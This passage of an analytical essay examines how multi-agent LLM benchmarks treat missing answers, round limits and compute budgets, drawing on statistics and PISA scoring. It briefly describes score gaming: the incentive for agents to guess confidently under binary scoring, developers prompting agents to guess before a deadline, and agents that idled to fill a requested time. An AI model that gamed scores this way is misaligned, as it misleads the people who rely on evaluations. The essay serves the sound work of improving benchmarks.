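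Huang and colleagues test single agents, so they avoid this problem. In a team benchmark, it would make more sense to repeat only the runs that an outside fault interrupted.

### Substituting a default or a moderator's choice

A harness can also record a default in place of a missing answer. In a leader election, for example, it could record "No" for every agent that gives no answer. If one agent said "Yes" and all the others crashed, the run would then count as a perfect election.

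A moderator is a less crude way to do this. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model, the coordinator, sends the others a strategy, collects their separate answers and combines them into one final output. A benchmark can score that output without looking at the individual answers. The score then measures the whole system, including the coordinator, which is what a user cares about. If one agent gives no answer, the coordinator can still produce an output from the rest, and the results may not show that an answer was missing.

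A strong coordinator could therefore compensate for a weak team and produce a good final answer. A coordinator could also produce a wrong final answer by rejecting a correct one because most agents disagree with it.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents who were right at first but in the minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in only 5.8%. A moderator that follows the majority would also overrule a correct minority. Adding a hierarchy made groups switch between answers less often, but it did not reduce failures overall.

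Pitre and colleagues compared teams of three and seven agents on the same questions. The larger teams did not fail significantly less often, and failures that followed an abstention were more common among them. In these debates every agent sees the same question, so the results may not carry over to Silo-Bench, where each agent has different data. But they give little reason to assume that the rest of a team can reliably make up for an agent that doesn't answer.

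### One run, six scores

The three-agent example from the previous section shows how much the rule matters. Agents 0 and 1 submitted the correct answer, 88, while agent 2 waited for agent 1's number, 57, which never arrived. Now suppose that agent 1 holds 95 instead. The same messages go to the same agents, and agents 0 and 1 submit 95. Agent 2 is again left waiting, and if asked for an answer, it gives the largest number it has seen, 88.

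| Rule | Result if agent 1 holds 57 | Result if agent 1 holds 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Score the missing answer as zero | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Force an answer after the last round | 100% | 66.7% |
| Report the timeout separately | 2 correct, 0 wrong, 1 missing | 2 correct, 0 wrong, 1 missing |
| Grade the last figure agent 2 sent | 100% | 66.7% |
| Exclude the run and repeat it | No score from this run | No score from this run |
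| Substitute the majority's answer | 100% | 100% |

The team makes the same communication error in both versions. If the harness forces an answer or grades the last figure, the result depends on which agent holds the largest number. Substituting the majority's answer hides the error completely. Scoring the missing answer as zero gives both versions the same score, but only the separate count shows that an answer is missing.

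### Why guessing costs the agent nothing

When a null answer and a wrong answer both score zero, an agent that is about to run out of time should always guess. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is above zero even when p is small.

In a Silo-Bench run, a guess in the last round can't hurt anyone. An agent that guesses in round 5 also faces no penalty itself, but the guess removes it from the team while others may still need it, which can lower the team's score.

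*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models in general. Most of the influential tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, so the scoring encourages confident guessing and helps keep false statements common.

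Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to penalise errors accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An agent that is 90% sure can expect 0.6 points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points and should abstain.

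The argument shows how an agent should act to maximise its score, but not how agents will act if nobody has trained them on the benchmark or told them how it is scored. Silo-Bench's printed prompt doesn't mention the round limit, so an agent can't plan a guess just before it. The agent may have learned a general habit of guessing from training on other tasks, which could contribute to the benchmark's premature submissions. But an agent that wrongly believes it has all the data would also submit too early.

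*Can AI Agents Agree?* offers some evidence that agents don't automatically follow the incentive. Its voting prompt shows the current round and the limit. Under the version of the instructions that mentions malicious agents, an agent loses if the deadline passes without agreement or if the game stops while agents hold different numbers. So in round 50, an agent had nothing to lose by voting to stop. If the agents had reasoned this way, many of the timeouts would have become invalid consensus or, with luck, valid consensus, but timeouts dominated.

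This is weak evidence, because both models are small and the voting prompt is a question about whether the agents have reached consensus. An agent that answers it truthfully will vote to continue.

Kalai and colleagues discuss models that can choose whether to answer or abstain. Many null answers involve no such choice, as when an agent's server has crashed, and changing the reward for not answering would not affect those cases.

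The incentive may influence developers more, who do know the scoring rule. A developer could instruct agents to submit a best guess by round 99. If some agents would otherwise have timed out, the success rate would probably rise, even though the agents were no better at sharing information.

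## How much counting missing answers as wrong can move a score

A success rate combines the share of agents that submit an answer with the share of submitted answers that are right. Suppose that in a team of N agents, c submit the correct answer, w submit a wrong one and m submit nothing. A harness that counts null answers as wrong gives the team a score of c/N, which is a product of two fractions:

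c/N = (c + w)/N × c/(c + w) = R × A

Here R is the submission rate and A is the accuracy among submitters. A team scores 40% if all its agents answer and 40% are right, or if half answer and 80% of those are right.

The identity also holds for a whole configuration if A is the average score divided by the average submission rate, but it can fail if A is the average of each run's own accuracy. Suppose all ten agents in one run submit the correct answer, while in another run only two of ten submit and both are wrong. The average score is 50% and the average submission rate is 60%. Ten of the 12 submitted answers are right, so A is 83%, and 0.60 × 0.83 gives the correct score of 50%. Averaging the two runs' accuracies, 100% and 0%, would make A 50% and give a score of 30%.

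### How a less accurate system can rank first

The figures in this table are invented. Each system has 1,000 agents in total, spread over many runs.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 380 | 360 |
| Wrong answers | 570 | 240 |
| Missing answers | 50 | 400 |
| Submission rate, R | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy among submitters, A | 40% | 60% |
| Success rate, R × A | 38% | 36% |

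X ranks first although most of its submitted answers are wrong and most of Y's are right. The 2-point gap can be split into a part due to R and a part due to A:

S_X − S_Y = (R_X − R_Y) × (A_X + A_Y)/2 + (A_X − A_Y) × (R_X + R_Y)/2

X gains 17.5 points from its higher submission rate (0.35 × 0.50) and loses 15.5 points from its lower accuracy (0.20 × 0.775). The formula uses averages because the split depends on which system's values are held fixed. The gain from submitting more often is 14 points with X's accuracy and 21 with Y's. The split is only arithmetic and doesn't predict what would happen if more of Y's agents submitted answers. Y's score would rise only if some of those additional answers were right.

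Liu and colleagues don't publish submission rates for Silo-Bench, but their partial correctness scores give a minimum. No agent can earn a quality grade above 1, and an agent with a null answer presumably earns 0, so the average grade can't exceed the submission rate. GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.8% on partial correctness on the Level I tasks, so at least 56.8% of its agents must have submitted something. Its success rate was 27.4%, which means at most 48% of its submitted answers were right (27.4/56.8).

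DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 62.0% on the same tasks. Accuracy among submitters is never lower than the success rate, so at least 62% of DeepSeek's submitted answers were right. Null answers so can't fully explain DeepSeek's lead at Level I. They could at Levels II and III, where the two models' possible ranges of accuracy among submitters overlap. At Level II, for instance, DeepSeek's accuracy could have been as low as 35% and GPT-OSS-120B's as high as 41%.

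### What the silent agents might have answered

If every agent had answered, the share of correct answers would have been between c/N, if all the missing answers were wrong, and (c + m)/N, if all were right. The range is 38% to 43% for system X and 36% to 76% for system Y, so Y could have been far better than X or slightly worse.

Horowitz and Manski (1995) applied the same reasoning to surveys that some people don't answer. Except in special cases, researchers can't calculate a single figure for the population from such a survey without untestable assumptions, but they can calculate bounds. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about why answers are missing. Their width equals the share of missing answers, and they are often too wide to be useful. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, likewise stresses that data alone are never enough to draw conclusions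 about a population.

The success rate is an exact measure of how many correct answers the team delivered, but it is only a lower bound on how many the agents could have given.

The bounds also apply to relative coordination cost, which compares a team with a single agent that has all the data. On Level I tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 96.7% of the time alone and 82.0% in teams of two, a coordination cost of 15%. If 5% of the agents in those teams submitted nothing but would all have answered correctly, counting them as right would raise the team score to 87.0% and lower the coordination cost to 10%. The 5% is hypothetical, but at that rate missing answers could account for a third of the apparent coordination cost.

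Reporting A alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the agents that don't submit may have had harder work. Suppose 100 agents pass a running total down a line. The 60 agents near the start all submit, and 54 of them are right. The 40 near the end wait longer and depend on more teammates. Only ten of them submit, and three are right. The success rate is 57%, while A is 57/70, or 81%. A is higher mainly because it leaves out most of the agents with the harder job.

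The best estimate depends on why the answers are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the cause, and statisticians now distinguish three cases:

- **Missing completely at random:** Every agent has the same chance of having no answer, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines the term. A server that drops agents by pure chance would be an example. A is then a fair estimate of how the whole team would have done.
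- **Missing at random:** The chance depends only on recorded facts, such as an agent's place in the line. If the silent agents near the end would have been right as often as the ones that answered, 30% of all 40 would have been right. The estimate for the team is then 54 + 12 = 66%.
- **Missing not at random:** The chance depends on the missing answer itself, even among agents in the same position. If agents near the end submit nothing because they haven't worked out the result, 66% is too high and the true figure could be as low as 57%.

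The worst-case bounds for this team run from 57% to 87%, so all three estimates fit the same data. The submitted answers can't show which estimate is right, because they don't include the silent agents' answers. The US National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) gives the same warning about medical research. One method it discusses, "last observation carried forward", replaces a patient's missing measurement with the most recent one. A harness that grades the last figure an agent sent to its teammates does much the same. The National Academies report warns that people who use such methods don't always know what they are assuming.

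In a team, one agent can cause another to give no answer. In the earlier three-agent example, two agents submitted the correct maximum and left before the third had the data it needed. A is 100% in that run because it counts only the two agents that answered. A benchmark that ranked teams by A would miss this coordination failure and reward silence. Publishing c, w and m together avoids both problems.

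### Why larger teams suffer more under unanimous success

Suppose each agent in a team of N agents has a 1% chance of submitting nothing and is otherwise always right. On average, 99% of agents are correct, whatever the size of the team. If the failures are independent, the chance that every agent is correct is 0.99^N.

| Agents in team | Average share correct | Unanimous success, independent failures | Unanimous success, whole team fails together |
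|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 20 | 99% | 81.8% | 99% |
| 50 | 99% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 36.6% | 99% |

In the column for independent failures, each agent is just as reliable in a team of 100 as in a team of two, but a large team has more chances for something to go wrong. A reader who saw only that column could wrongly conclude that agents coordinate much worse in large teams. The last column assumes that agents fail only together, from a shared fault such as a server crash, so one run in a hundred fails at every team size.

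Real runs probably have a mixture of independent and shared failures. If each agent has a 0.5% chance of failing alone and the whole team has a 0.5% chance of crashing, the submission rate is still about 99%, but a team of 100 achieves unanimous success only 60% of the time. Researchers can roughly estimate the mixture by comparing the submission rate with the share of runs that have no missing answers. When 1% of answers are missing in teams of 100, the failures are mostly independent if nearly two thirds of runs have at least one missing answer, and they share a cause if all the missing answers come from 1% of the runs.

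Unanimous success also has worst-case bounds. The upper bound is the share of runs without a wrong answer, because one wrong answer makes a run fail, but a run with only correct and missing answers could have succeeded. In the example with independent failures, agents never submit a wrong answer, so the upper bound is 100% for every team size, while the reported figure for teams of 100 is 37%.

This effect can't explain why Silo-Bench scores fall as teams grow. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate drops from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100, but that rate is the average share of agents that answer correctly. If each agent's chance of giving no answer stayed the same as teams grew, missing answers would lower the rate equally at every team size.

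Agents in larger teams must therefore have submitted less often, been wrong more often when they did submit, or both. Null answers could contribute to the decline if agents in larger teams time out more often, for example because they have more teammates to wait for.

### What a missing answer does to a vote

Many systems need only one answer from the whole team and choose it by a vote. A null answer then works as an abstention or as a vote against, depending on the voting rule. Suppose 45 of 100 agents submit the correct answer, 15 submit the same wrong answer and 40 submit nothing. If the most common answer wins, the team is right. If an answer needs the support of more than half of all the agents, the team has no decision. A quorum, meaning a minimum number of votes, can also prevent a decision. The team would miss a quorum of two thirds because only 60 agents voted, even though three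 quarters of those votes agree.

Null answers can also change the winner. In a team of nine, five agents may have the correct answer and four the same wrong one. If two of the five never submit, the wrong answer wins four votes to three. This cannot happen if the winner's lead is larger than the number of missing votes. In the team of 100, the correct answer leads by 30 votes, so 40 missing votes could have changed the winner.

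When agents fail independently, adding more of them makes unanimous success less likely but a correct majority more likely. If each agent fails to submit 1% of the time and is otherwise right, and more than half must submit the correct answer, a team of two needs both agents and succeeds 98% of the time. A team of five can lose two agents and succeeds 99.999% of the time. If all the agents fail together, team size has no effect and both the unanimity and majority rules give 99%.

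A vote can hide errors as well as missing answers. Liu and colleagues describe a Silo-Bench run in which 100 agents had to compute a checksum, a single number derived from all the data. 86 agents submitted the value 146, and the other 14 submitted 11 different values. The paper doesn't state whether 146 was correct. If 146 was correct, the success rate was 86%, the run failed the unanimous test, and a vote would have given the right answer.

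However, the paper gives 114 as the correct answer in a 100-agent run of the same task. If both runs used the same data, 146 was wrong, and a vote would have returned it with 86% support. At most four agents could then have been right, because the 14 that did not answer 146 gave 11 different values.

### How PISA changed its rule for unanswered questions

Designers of school tests face the same choice when a pupil leaves a question blank. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world. The *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) distinguishes between skipping a question and running out of time. A question is *omitted* if the pupil leaves it blank but answers a later one, and *not reached* if the pupil answers neither it nor anything after it in the same part of the test.

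Before 2015, PISA counted both kinds of blank as wrong. Since then it has counted only omitted questions as wrong, and has treated questions a pupil didn't reach as if they weren't on that pupil's test. The statistical model that estimates pupils' ability still uses the number of questions they didn't reach. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), PISA kept this rule in 2022 and also treats a question as not reached if it malfunctioned during the test. An agent benchmark could use a similar rule for answers lost to a fault in the harness.

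Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, rescored the 2018 mathematics results of 45 countries under different rules for missing answers. The scale has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Sweden, which had the highest share of unreached questions (5.9%), scored 491.8 when every blank was counted as wrong and 499.1 when unreached questions were left out. The 7-point difference is almost three times the standard error of Sweden's average, which reflects how much the average could vary if different pupils were tested.

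Ireland had few blanks, so it lost ground when other countries' blanks stopped counting against them. Its rank varied from 15th to 23rd across 11 scoring methods. Most countries moved much less, with an average gap of 2.4 places between a country's best and worst rank. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) tested several changes to the 2015 scoring, including leaving out questions not reached, and found that almost all made very little difference. The choice of scoring rule seems to matter most for countries with unusually many or few blanks, and the same would be true of AI systems.

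Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argued in *Science* in 2021 that PISA scores mix ability with test-taking behaviour, such as how fast pupils work and how often they skip questions. They want PISA to report the two separately. According to a summary from Freie Universität Berlin, country rankings can change depending on which aspects of that behaviour get the most weight. The equivalent for agents would be to report R and A next to the success rate.

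Robitzsch objects that pupils often skip questions because they don't know the answer. Ignoring blanks would then overestimate their ability, and a country could raise its average by telling pupils to skip anything they found hard. His analysis supports the claim that skipping is linked to not knowing the answer. For 35 of the 45 countries, counting blanks as wrong fitted the data better than a model in which skipping depended on a pupil's general tendency to skip but not on whether the pupil could answer the question. A more flexible model that allows for both fitted best for 44 countries. Under that model, Sweden scored 497.9, between its score with all blanks counted as wrong and the 501.3 it would get with all blanks ignored.

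Robitzsch also ran simulations in which the true abilities were known. When 30% of answers were missing and pupils left blanks only where they would have been wrong, counting blanks as wrong was as accurate as having all the answers. Ignoring them made the error in the estimated average about four times as large. When blanks had nothing to do with whether the pupil knew the answer, counting them as wrong made the error almost seven times as large, while ignoring them made it less than twice as large. Either rule can therefore badly distort the estimate if it doesn't fit the reason for the blanks. In *Response Time-Based Treatment of Omitted Responses*, Frey and colleagues conclude that no fixed scoring rule is a sound solution.

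Not knowing the answer made pupils much more likely to skip questions that required a written answer, but only slightly more likely to skip multiple-choice questions, where they could guess. Most Silo-Bench tasks are more like written-answer questions, because an agent has to work out a number or a list. This is a reason to suspect that many silent agents would have been wrong, although agents can also fail to answer for reasons that don't apply to pupils, such as crashing or waiting for messages from an agent that has left.

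For multiple-choice questions, Robitzsch also tested a rule that gives a blank the score a random guess would earn on average, such as a quarter of a point with four options. An agent benchmark with a fixed list of answers could do the same, and guessing at random would then score no better on average than not answering. In a task with thousands of possible answers, the credit would be close to zero, so the rule would barely differ from counting a null answer as wrong.

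PISA can leave out the questions a pupil didn't reach because it can score the pupil on their other answers. A Silo-Bench agent submits only one answer per run, so leaving out a missing answer removes the agent from the score. The result is A, with its selection problems.

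## How a fixed round budget shapes the result

Some answers are null only because the run ended before the agent submitted one. An agent that would have submitted the right answer in round 101 of a Silo-Bench run counts as wrong, but it would count as right under a limit of 150 rounds. A score therefore applies only to the round budget used, and a different budget might have produced a different ranking.

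### One point on a curve

Suppose a benchmark tests two teams under four different limits. These success rates are invented:

| Round budget | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team P | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Team Q | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% |

P is quick but gains nothing after round 25. Q's agents take longer to get organised but end up with more correct answers. P leads by 10 points with a limit of 25 rounds, and Q leads by 5 with a limit of 50. P is the better choice for someone who needs answers fast, and Q for someone who can wait. A reader who sees only one column can't tell that the choice depends on the limit.

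In Silo-Bench, a curve like this can only rise or stay level. Submissions are final and the prompt printed in the paper doesn't mention the limit, so apart from chance, the first 50 rounds of a run are the same whether the limit is 50 or 100. Zhang and colleagues could therefore draw the curve for every budget up to 100 without new runs, by counting the correct answers submitted by the end of each round in their existing logs.

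The score can also fall as the round limit rises if the harness collects answers after the last round, as in AgentsNet. An agent that is right in round 4 may have changed its answer by round 6.

### The same limit for 2 agents and for 100

In the prefix-sum relay described earlier, the running total reaches the last of 100 agents only in round 100, the last one allowed, so one lost round leaves that agent without an answer. A team of two finishes in round 2, with 98 rounds left.

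Small delays at every step lower the success rate much more. If each agent after the first adds h rounds, agent k can submit in round 1 + h(k − 1). Every agent passes the total on at once when h = 1, while h = 3 means that every agent first asks its predecessor to confirm the total, which adds one round for the question and one for the reply. The table gives the success rate if no agent makes an arithmetic mistake and agents that run out of rounds submit nothing.

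| Team size | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 34% |

In each column, the agents behave the same way at every team size, and every figure in the table would be 100% if the limit were 298 rounds. A reader looking at the last column might still conclude that coordination breaks down somewhere above 20 agents.

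The limit does not affect all strategies equally. These are four ways for 100 agents to work out their running totals:

| Plan | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the total down the line | 100 | 99 |
| Send partial sums 1, 2, 4, 8, … places down the line | 8 | 573 |
| Send everything to one agent, which returns each agent's total | 3 | 198 |
| Every agent broadcasts its own sum | 2 | 100 broadcasts |

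A team that broadcasts needs two rounds regardless of its size, so the limit never affects it. The plan with one collector is nearly as fast if the harness lets an agent send 99 messages in one round. A 100-round limit therefore penalises the plan that sends the fewest messages.

Agents choose something like the relay. Zhang and colleagues mapped the messages between 20 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 working on the prefix-sum task. Most went to immediate neighbours, and some redundant ones went to agents further away. A team of 20 has plenty of rounds for this.

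The published scores suggest that the round limit is not the main reason large teams do badly. On Level II tasks, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 55.3% with five agents to 28.3% with ten, although a relay of ten leaves 90 rounds to spare. Between 50 and 100 agents, as the relay's spare rounds drop to zero, the rate fell only from 17.4% to 14.3%. The short average length of failed runs also suggests that the limit is not the main cause, if that average includes timeouts. The limit could still matter for particular tasks or models.

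*AgentsNet* adapts the number of rounds to the network. Its agents can message only their neighbours, so information may need several rounds to reach everyone. Leader election and consensus involve the whole network, so agents get 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the diameter, the largest number of steps between any two agents. That is enough for every pair to exchange information at least once. For the three tasks that depend mainly on neighbours, teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents get 4, 5 and 6 rounds respectively.

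Silo-Bench couldn't simply copy the formula. Its agents can write to anyone, so every team has a diameter of 1 and would get three rounds, while a line of 100 agents has a diameter of 99 and would get 199. Three rounds are just enough for the plan with one collector, if all the agents already know who the collector is. The designers would have to decide which plans the limit should leave room for.

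### Whether the agents know about the deadline

In AgentsNet, agents learn at the start that they must answer after a fixed number of rounds. In Berdoz and colleagues' consensus game, agents see the current round number and the final round number when they vote. Silo-Bench agents get no such information, so they can't tell that a relay with checks will take too long.

When agents can see the deadline, planning for it is part of the task and a team that runs out of time has planned badly, whereas a hidden deadline may cut off a team that was following a sensible plan. Showing the deadline also means that each round budget on the curve needs its own runs, because agents that know they have 100 rounds may act differently from the start than agents that know they have 50.

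Knowing the deadline helps only if agents can manage their time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this for single agents, using clock time rather than rounds. It asked each agent to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and only 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer. Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, mostly taking as long as the task needed regardless of the instruction.

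Keeping to a given time and predicting how much time a task needs turned out to be different skills. When the agents forecast their own running time without being given a target time, Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, Fable's by 2.6 and Sol's by 3.8, and most were too high. If agents also overestimate how many rounds a task needs, those that know the deadline might reject a plan they had time for.

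The agents estimated the length of a finished run well as long as the transcript contained timestamps and similar cues. When the researchers removed the cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. This is a reason to show the round number in every prompt, as the consensus game does, and not just announce the limit at the start. However, rounds should be easier to track than minutes because each one leaves a trace in the agent's history. The agents in AgentTime also had to fill a set period rather than finish before a deadline.

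For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

### What happened when Terminal-Bench agents got more time

Time limits matter much more on Terminal-Bench. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, released the result as version 2.1 and ran 19 combinations of model and harness on it. More than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models. Among the weakest agents, timeouts were more common than wrong answers.

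When the time runs out, the harness grades whatever the agent has done, and 11.8% of graded timeouts pass. At that rate, if 30% of an agent's attempts timed out, scoring them all as zero would lower its score by about 3.5 percentage points.

These figures leave out about 27% of the original attempts, because Buchanan and colleagues filtered out infrastructure faults such as provider outages and sandbox crashes. That is the right choice for a study of agents' behaviour, but with so many faults, the way they are counted can change a score substantially. If 27% of an agent's attempts hit a fault and it passed 60% of the rest, counting the faults as failures would lower its pass rate to 44%.

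To see how many failures happened only because agents ran out of time, the researchers raised the limit for some agents, up to 32 times the original. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, a simpler harness that runs any model. With the longest limit, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mostly makes these models faster, so the standard scores overstate how much it improves their capability.

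With more time, the curves for three smaller open models, Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, kept rising for a while and then flattened below the others. Most of the tasks still unsolved at the largest budget did not end in timeouts. So a weak agent that times out under the standard limit might have succeeded with another hour, or might have failed however long it ran.

On the repaired version, GLM 5.1 solved many tasks with a small budget and finished ahead of GPT-5.4, which needed more time and tokens to reach a high level. On the old version, GPT-5.4 finished ahead. If GLM 5.1 also led at small budgets there, GPT-5.4 overtook it as the budget grew.

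Buchanan and colleagues require that a known correct solution runs reliably within the limit, and they don't tune the limit to any particular model. Where a limit is too tight for that solution, they generally aim for at least 1.5 times what it needs. By that standard, Silo-Bench's limit is too low for a relay of 100 agents, which would need a limit of 150 rounds. It is high enough for a relay of 50, which gets twice the rounds it needs, and for a broadcast at any team size.

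### When another round does harm

Terminal-Bench agents can stop when they have finished. If a harness makes agents continue for a fixed number of rounds, they may abandon a correct answer.

*DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a manager sets a goal for each round, and agents with different roles receive the messages that best match their descriptions of what they need. The manager normally also decides when to stop, but the researchers switched this off to measure the effect of the number of rounds. The best number differed between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and Math-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Accuracy on HumanEval peaked at 92.07% after five rounds and then fell slightly, while accuracy on Math-500 peaked at 87.14% after nine.

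The exact peaks are uncertain. The mathematics test appears to have used only 70 problems, so one problem changes the score by 1.4 points, and the highest of several noisy scores will tend to overstate the true accuracy. Both peak values are also identical to the main results for the model MiMo-V2-Flash, although Lu and colleagues say the manager decided when to stop in the main runs. Either the manager's decisions happened to match the accuracy of the best fixed number of rounds exactly, or the main results were taken from the peak scores.

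An average can hide how much changes from round to round. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, separated the wrong answers discussion corrects from the right answers it turns wrong. In their synthetic task, one agent has independent evidence and the others share evidence that can mislead them all in the same way. Three copies of the small model Gemma-3-4B answered independently in round 1 and exchanged messages after that.

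| | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 17.83% | 43.50% |
| Right answers spoiled | 1.50% | 21.50% |

If the percentages apply to initially wrong and initially right answers, the third round raises accuracy only when fewer than about 56% of the initial answers are right. A team that starts at 40% accuracy reaches 50% after two rounds and 58% after three, while a team that starts at 80% reaches 82% after two rounds but drops to 72% after three. The third round shrinks the gap between these two teams from 32 points to 14, so a benchmark that allowed three rounds would make them look much more alike than one that allowed two.

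Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a general version of this threshold. Suppose that in each round of communication a wrong answer becomes right with probability c, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability s. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change in one round is

(1 − p)c − ps,

which is negative when p is greater than c/(c + s). Agents above that level get worse with every round and agents below it get better, so more rounds bring strong and weak teams closer together.

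The formula assumes that c and s stay the same from round to round, but they changed in the experiment by Meng and colleagues. If the first exchange of messages spoils 1.5% of right answers and corrects 17.83% of wrong ones, constant rates would make about 2.7% of the initially right answers wrong after two exchanges, but the actual figure was 21.5%. The second exchange did far more damage than the first, so nobody could have predicted the effect of a third round from the results after two. The experiment used a small model on a task designed to mislead it, and stronger models may change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

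### Stopping when agreement lasts

A harness can stop when the agents agree instead of after a fixed number of rounds. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed limits waste rounds on easy problems and cut off hard ones. Their three models needed an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 4.1 on AIME, a competition for strong pupils. A four-round limit would be twice the average needed for GSM8K and would cut off some AIME discussions.

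The first answer that most agents agree on can be wrong. In an example from Ruan and colleagues' paper, two of three agents answer 17 and one answers 13, the correct number. After they read each other's reasoning, one of the two switches, making 13 the majority answer. Their system, Aegean, therefore waits until enough agents have supported the same answer for a set number of rounds. On GSM8K, accuracy was 85% when Aegean stopped at the first agreement and about 98% when it waited for two rounds in a row. Waiting for three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy.

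Aegean used 1.1 to 4.4 times fewer tokens than a system that used fixed round limits and waited for every agent, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 points lower. It saved the most tokens on the easy problems. It still needs a maximum number of rounds, five by default, for teams that never agree.

Aegean's guarantee that later answers are at least as good as earlier ones assumes that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. This is a strong assumption, and the paper's own test casts doubt on it. On AIME, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3% to 54.4% after reading solutions by DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 had scored 70% alone. If Llama had always matched the better solution, it would have scored at least 70%. The spoiled answers in the echo-chamber experiment violate the assumption more directly.

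Agents can also agree on a wrong answer and stick to it, and some tasks don't require them to agree. In the prefix-sum task, each agent has a different part of the list and so a different correct answer. A harness could still end the run once every agent's answer stops changing, but an agent waiting for data may repeat the same incomplete answer for many rounds.

### Equal rounds are not equal compute

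A common round limit may look like an equal budget, but a round costs more in a large team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers from a single agent would use as many tokens as a discussion among K agents over T rounds. If every agent reads the latest message from each of the others, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt it reads. The first term counts the calls to the model and the second counts the cost of reading messages. With r = 0.5, three rounds cost as much as 8 single answers for a team of two, and as much as 10,200 for a team of 100. That is 4 per agent in the small team and 102 per agent in the large one. If agents reread the whole history in every round, the cost also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

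Counting messages doesn't solve the problem either. The relay sends only 99 messages, but the harness activates every waiting agent in every round. If each agent submits as soon as it has passed on the total, the relay takes 5,050 activations, while a broadcast takes 200.

Silo-Bench reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 produced an average of 12.1 tokens per round in teams of two and 1,093.8 in teams of 100, about 90 times as many for 50 times as many agents. These figures include only the tokens agents write, not those they read in messages.

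The figure of 12.1 is also suspiciously low, since two agents can hardly write two useful messages in 12 tokens. Zhang and colleagues divide the total by what they call the maximum number of rounds executed, but elsewhere they use the same symbol for the round limit. If they divided by 100 even when a run ended after five rounds, the measure understates the tokens used per round. Raising the limit to 200 would then halve the reported figure for every run that ends early, even if the agents behaved exactly the same.

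Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that researchers record six resources for every comparison: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, running time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. Few studies can match all six, so researchers should declare in advance which ones they will match. A team then gets credit for beating a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of those resources. If a baseline used no more than the team and did at least as well, the team's communication was not worth the resources it used.

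He applied this framework to nine published studies. Many evaluations compare a team with one attempt by one agent, so the team may win only because it had more attempts. A fairer baseline is the most common of several answers from the same model, or a single agent with a matching budget. Against such baselines, multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. Among 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage once the single agent could also sample several answers.

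In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time across 14 pairs of model and benchmark. Five agents that debated for two rounds reached 71.5%, but a vote among their first answers, before they had exchanged any messages, reached 74.7%. In this case, discussion used more resources and lowered accuracy, so it doesn't explain the debate's gain over a single attempt.

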